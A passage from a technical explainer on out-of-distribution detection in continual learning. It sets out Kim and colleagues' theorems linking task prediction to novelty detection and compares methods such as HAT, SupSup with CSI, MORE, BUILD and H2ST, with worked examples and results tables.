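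*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term "OOD forgetting" for a loss of robustness, whereas ElAraby and colleagues measure a loss of the ability to recognise new classes. The paper studies Pi0, a pretrained model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, as it learns tasks in sequence with replay. The model kept its performance on old tasks under the original conditions, but its performance on the same tasks under seven kinds of changed conditions got worse as the sequence went on. Here "OOD" refers to familiar tasks in unfamiliar conditions, which the model is supposed to complete rather than reject.

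## Detection as a component of class-incremental learning

Both benchmarks attach a detector to a learner whose accuracy does not depend on it. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, argue that novelty detection and class-incremental learning belong together, because a class-incremental learner cannot pick the right class without picking the right task. An image from task 2 is novel relative to task 1, so picking the task amounts to running one novelty test per task.

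### The class probability as a product

Suppose the driving model learned cars and pedestrians as task 1, and e-scooter riders and cyclists as task 2. For an input x and a class j that belongs to task k,

P(class j | x) = P(class j | task k, x) · P(task k | x)

By the product rule, the probability of a class is the probability of the class given its task (within-task prediction) times the probability of the task (task prediction). There is no sum over tasks because each class belongs to exactly one task.

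For a picture of an e-scooter rider, the model might assign "rider" a probability of 0.9 within task 2 and "pedestrian" 0.95 within task 1. If it assigns each task a probability of 0.5, "rider" gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and "pedestrian" gets 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so the model picks the wrong class. If the probability of task 2 rises to 0.8, "rider" gets 0.72 and "pedestrian" gets 0.19.

When the model is told the task at test time, the second factor is 1. This is why elastic weight consolidation did so much better with the task given than without it in the comparison by van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias.

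### Bounds in both directions

Kim and colleagues measure each part by its cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

class loss = within-task loss + task loss

In the example, 0.80 = 0.11 + 0.69. The first theorem follows: if the within-task loss is at most ε and the task loss is at most δ, the class loss is at most ε + δ. The derivation assumes that neither the tasks nor the classes within a task overlap. It applies to a finished model, however it was trained.

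The second theorem connects task prediction to detection. Let d_k be the probability that the detector for task k gives to "x belongs to task k". Its loss is −log d_k if x does belong to the task and −log(1 − d_k) if it doesn't. The theorem works in both directions:

- A task predictor with a loss of at most δ yields a detector for every task with a loss of at most δ. The detector simply uses the task probability as d_k.
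- Detectors with losses of at most δ_k yield a task predictor. Dividing each d_k by the sum of all of them gives task probabilities, and the task loss is at most e^(δ_r) · Σ (1 − e^(−δ_k)), where r is the correct task and the sum runs over all tasks.

The third theorem bounds the class loss in terms of detection by adding the within-task loss ε to the second bound. The fourth theorem is the converse. If the class loss is at most η, there exist a within-task predictor, a task predictor and a detector for each task whose losses are also at most η. Each detector sums the class probabilities within its task.

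This converse is weaker than the phrase "necessary condition" suggests. A good classifier must yield good detectors, but these can be computed from its own outputs, so the converse does not require a separate detection module.

The bound in the other direction loosens as tasks accumulate. If every detector has a loss of 0.1, the correct task's detector outputs a probability of at least 0.905 and each of the others at most 0.095. In the worst case, the correct task then gets a probability of 90% with two tasks, 51% with ten and 9% with a hundred. Detectors that are adequate for a short sequence of tasks may therefore fail in a long one.

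The theorems also concern losses, whereas experiments usually report AUROC, which ignores the scale of the scores. Suppose the detector for task 1 gives its own images a score of 20 and all others 12, while the detector for task 2 gives its own images 10 and all others 2. Both have an AUROC of 100%, but every image from task 2 gets a higher score from the task 1 detector (12) than from the task 2 detector (10).

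### Learned tasks and classes never seen

The detectors in these theorems only have to separate learned tasks from one another, which Kim and colleagues call closed-world OOD detection. An image that a detector rejects for one task is still ID for the model as a whole. The fixed-split test measures open-world detection, which also requires rejecting images that belong to no learned task. Open-world detection implies closed-world detection, but not the reverse. For example, a picture of a skateboarder, which the driving model has never learned, still gets task probabilities that add up to one.

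The theorems can be extended by adding a pseudo-task called "none of these", whose probability is proportional to the product of all the (1 − d_k), where d_k is the detector output for task k. If the detectors for two tasks give 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability of "none of these" is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 71%. The same bounds then hold, but only if each detector also has a low loss on unseen classes, which classification accuracy on learned classes does not measure.

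### One mask per task

The theory suggests combining a strong detector for each task with a method that prevents forgetting within each task. Kim and colleagues start from two methods that keep tasks apart inside one network.

HAT learns a mask for each task that gives every neuron a value near 0 or 1, where a value near 1 means the task uses the neuron. During later training, HAT blocks changes to any weight that connects two neurons used by earlier tasks. Other weights can change without affecting those tasks, because their masks silence the unused neuron at one end. HAT also penalises the use of new neurons in each task, since a network whose neurons are all in use has no capacity left for another task.

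SupSup leaves the weights at their initial values. For each task, it searches for a subset of connections that performs well and stores it as a mask.

Both methods have a separate output head for each task and originally required the task label at test time. Kim and colleagues replaced their training with CSI, a detection method that learns features by contrasting images. CSI rotates each picture by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treats the rotated versions as separate classes, so the features have to distinguish a class from very similar images. At test time, the model averages each class's output over the four rotations and picks the class with the highest average across all heads. The combined method stores no images from earlier tasks.

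The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. AUROC compares each task's images with those of the other learned tasks.

| Method | AUROC between tasks | Accuracy, task given | Accuracy, task not given |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 77.7% | 84.0% | 41.1% |
| HAT with CSI | 84.5% | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| SupSup | 79.2% | 87.9% | 44.6% |
| SupSup with CSI | 86.8% | 93.0% | 65.1% |

The best replay method, DER++, reached 53.7% with 2,000 stored images. CSI improved both within-task accuracy and task prediction, but better task prediction contributed more to the gain. If only HAT's within-task accuracy had risen, from 84% to 92%, its accuracy when the task is not given would have been only about 45%.

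CSI also uses far more image augmentation than the other learners. When Kim and colleagues gave the same augmentation to three strong baselines, the baselines got worse. Averaged over five experiments, DER++ fell from 46.5% to 18.4%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the additional weight updates, which cause more forgetting.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues changed only the detection by applying ODIN to 13 trained learners. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, AUROC and accuracy moved in the same direction for 12 of the 13. The exception was LwF, which had the highest AUROC before the change, 88.3%, but an accuracy of only 45.3%, because it favours recent classes. The link was weaker on CIFAR-10, where four learners were exceptions. One of them, HAL, lost ten points of AUROC and gained twelve points of accuracy.

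Scores from separately trained heads can differ in scale, so Kim and colleagues use stored images to fit a multiplier and an offset for each head, an adjustment similar to TOOD's. This raised the average accuracy of HAT with CSI from 59.7% to 62.1%, and of SupSup with CSI from 61.2% to 61.7%.

### Replay images as outliers

Their other method, MORE, starts from a vision transformer pretrained on 611 ImageNet classes that do not resemble the test classes. Its weights stay frozen, and small added modules called adapters learn each task under HAT masks. MORE also keeps a replay buffer, but uses the stored images from earlier tasks unusually, as training examples for an additional "OOD" output in each new head. A later step, back-updating, trains the old heads with some images from the new task as OOD examples.

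At test time, MORE divides each class's softmax probability by the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean in the same task. Its accuracy averaged 71.6% over five experiments, compared with 66.9% for DER++ with the same pretrained network. Halving the buffer lowered MORE's accuracy to 71.4% and DER++'s to 62.2%, so a few stored images are enough when they serve only as outliers.

### BUILD: post-hoc scores in place of the buffer

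*Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Gupta, Angioni and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the larger benchmark, tests whether MORE needs its buffer, because storing images raises privacy problems and slows training. Its method, BUILD, keeps MORE's frozen transformer, adapters, masks and heads, but trains each head only on its own task, with no OOD output and no back-updating.

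Detection happens entirely at test time. Each head produces a softmax or energy score, with or without the Mahalanobis factor, and the highest score determines the class. Modifying the features first with ReAct, DICE or SCALE did not clearly improve on leaving them alone.

The table gives accuracy after the last task, then AUROC for distinguishing learned classes from those in later tasks. Each method uses the score that worked best for it, which is softmax with the Mahalanobis factor for MORE and energy with the same factor for BUILD.

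| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 5 tasks | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | 70.4% / 81.1% | 69.9% / 80.0% | not run | not run |
| MORE without back-updating | 71.7% / 80.7% | 70.2% / 78.2% | 63.4% / 81.2% | 61.9% / 81.3% |
| BUILD | 73.5% / 81.0% | 69.0% / 78.4% | 66.3% / 87.3% | 64.6% / 85.8% |

BUILD matched the buffer-based versions on CIFAR-100 and beat them on Tiny ImageNet. Most of its AUROC advantage on Tiny ImageNet came from the energy score, because MORE without back-updating reached 86.7% on five tasks when it also used that score. BUILD took about half of MORE's training time.

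BUILD also depended less on the choice of score. With the plain energy score on CIFAR-100 split into twenty tasks, its accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 25.1% for MORE without back-updating and 1.6% for full MORE. The energy score compares raw logit sizes between heads, and training with outliers probably left the heads on different scales.

BUILD is buffer-free in the sense that it saves no images, but its Mahalanobis factor needs saved statistics for each task. Gupta and colleagues name higher forgetting as the method's main limitation. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, forgetting was 8.6 points for BUILD and 3.1 for MORE without back-updating. Masks protect the old adapters, so much of the forgetting probably comes from old classes competing with more heads.

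### H2ST: a statistical test in place of a threshold

*H2ST* (Liu, Zhao and Guo, 2025) replaces the score threshold with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The learner has a separate classifier for each task, as in task-incremental learning, but must infer the task instead of being given it. Tasks may share labels, such as "normal" for both lung X-rays and liver scans.

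H2ST adds one small network per learned task and checks the tasks in order:

1. Pair incoming images with stored images of task 1 and compute features for both with the current classifier.
2. Let the small network guess which images are stored and which are new, then train it on the correct answers.
3. Compute a confidence interval for its accuracy over a window of recent pairs. If the interval includes 50%, the network cannot tell the two groups apart, and H2ST assigns the image to task 1 and stops.
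4. Otherwise, repeat with task 2, and so on. An image that fails the test for every task is OOD.

With a window of 50 pairs, the small network makes 100 guesses. If 55 are right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 45% to 65%, so H2ST assigns the images to task 1. If 70 are right, the interval runs from about 60% to 79%, and H2ST moves on to the next task. Because it stops early, H2ST runs (T + 1)/2 tests on average for T equally common tasks. With nine tasks, it took 16.7 milliseconds per input, compared with 22.0 for a version that always ran every test.

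The table shows averages over seven datasets, with plain replay as the learner. F1 treats ID as the positive class.

| Method | F1 | Correct task |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 54.3% | 27.0% |
| Energy score | 55.5% | 32.1% |
| MORE | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| H2ST | 86.5% | 88.1% |

The researchers used the correct labels to search for the best thresholds for the scores that need them, though a deployed system would not have those labels. Even so, most of these scores were nearly useless. In the streams with five tasks, the energy score reached an F1 of 54.4% on CIFAR-100, while a detector that accepted every image would have an F1 of 52.9%.

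H2ST pools evidence from a window of images, while the other methods judge one image at a time, and the comparison does not separate out this advantage. The window helps when neighbouring images come from the same task. With a street camera that records a car, a rider and a pedestrian within a second, the window would mix tasks. Kim and colleagues criticise an earlier task-prediction method for needing whole batches from a single task.

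The results also depend on novel images being common. The main streams with five tasks contain 6,000 images of each new task and 2,000 of each learned one. With 2,000 novel images and 4,000 per learned task, H2ST's F1 on CIFAR-100 dropped to 52.9%. A detector that accepted every image would reach about 87% on that stream.

H2ST avoids a score threshold, but users must still choose the window size and the significance level, which sets the width of the interval. A short window favours acceptance. With five pairs and eight correct guesses out of ten, the interval runs from about 44% to 97%, so H2ST would accept the images for lack of evidence. H2ST also depends heavily on the size of its buffer. Its average F1 was 41.0% with 40 stored images per task, 86.5% with 200 and 91.4% with 300.

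### What protected features cost

Masks keep the features of old tasks fixed, as in a fixed split, so stored statistics stay valid. MORE can calculate each task's means and covariance once and store them. The Mahalanobis factor computed from these statistics raised its accuracy by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Old features may still shift a little if tasks share the transformer's normalisation layers, which MORE and BUILD also train.

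HAT uses up neurons, while SupSup needs more storage with every task. With the pretrained transformer and twenty tasks, SupSup stored 45.7 million numbers, compared with 24.1 million for an ordinary replay method, not counting its replay buffer. Both HAT and SupSup need one forward pass per task because each mask produces different features. CSI's four rotations raise this to 40 passes per image after ten tasks.

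*Continual Out-of-Distribution Detection with Analytic Neural Collapse* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2026) avoids per-task training. When a network trains until its loss is near zero, the features of each class tend to shrink towards their mean, which suits distance-based scores. Forgetting prevents this in continual learning, so the method computes the same geometry from the features of a frozen pretrained model. It outperformed earlier methods at both continual learning and OOD detection.

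A model with fixed features may or may not be able to recognise classes it has never seen. *Learning After Model Deployment* classifies the combination of masks and OOD detection as a method for traditional class-incremental learning, not for learning in an open world. Kim and colleagues tested both abilities with the pretrained transformer. The table gives averages over their five experiments, and AUROC measures how well the model separates learned classes from those of later tasks.

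| Learner | Accuracy | AUROC, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| PASS | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| DER++ | 66.9% | 78.1% |
| SupSup | 62.7% | 80.9% |
| HAT | 62.7% | 80.5% |
| MUC | 58.8% | 81.0% |

MORE had the highest accuracy and AUROC, but it beat MUC by almost 13 points in accuracy and only 1.2 in AUROC. MUC detected unseen classes better than MORE in both Tiny ImageNet experiments.

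Classification accuracy and detection of unseen classes can move in opposite directions within one trained network. Gupta and colleagues ran MORE without back-updating on Tiny ImageNet, split into five tasks, and changed only the scoring function. Replacing softmax with energy lowered accuracy from 59.9% to 44.2%, because the model chose the wrong head more often, but raised AUROC on unseen classes from 76.8% to 84.5%.
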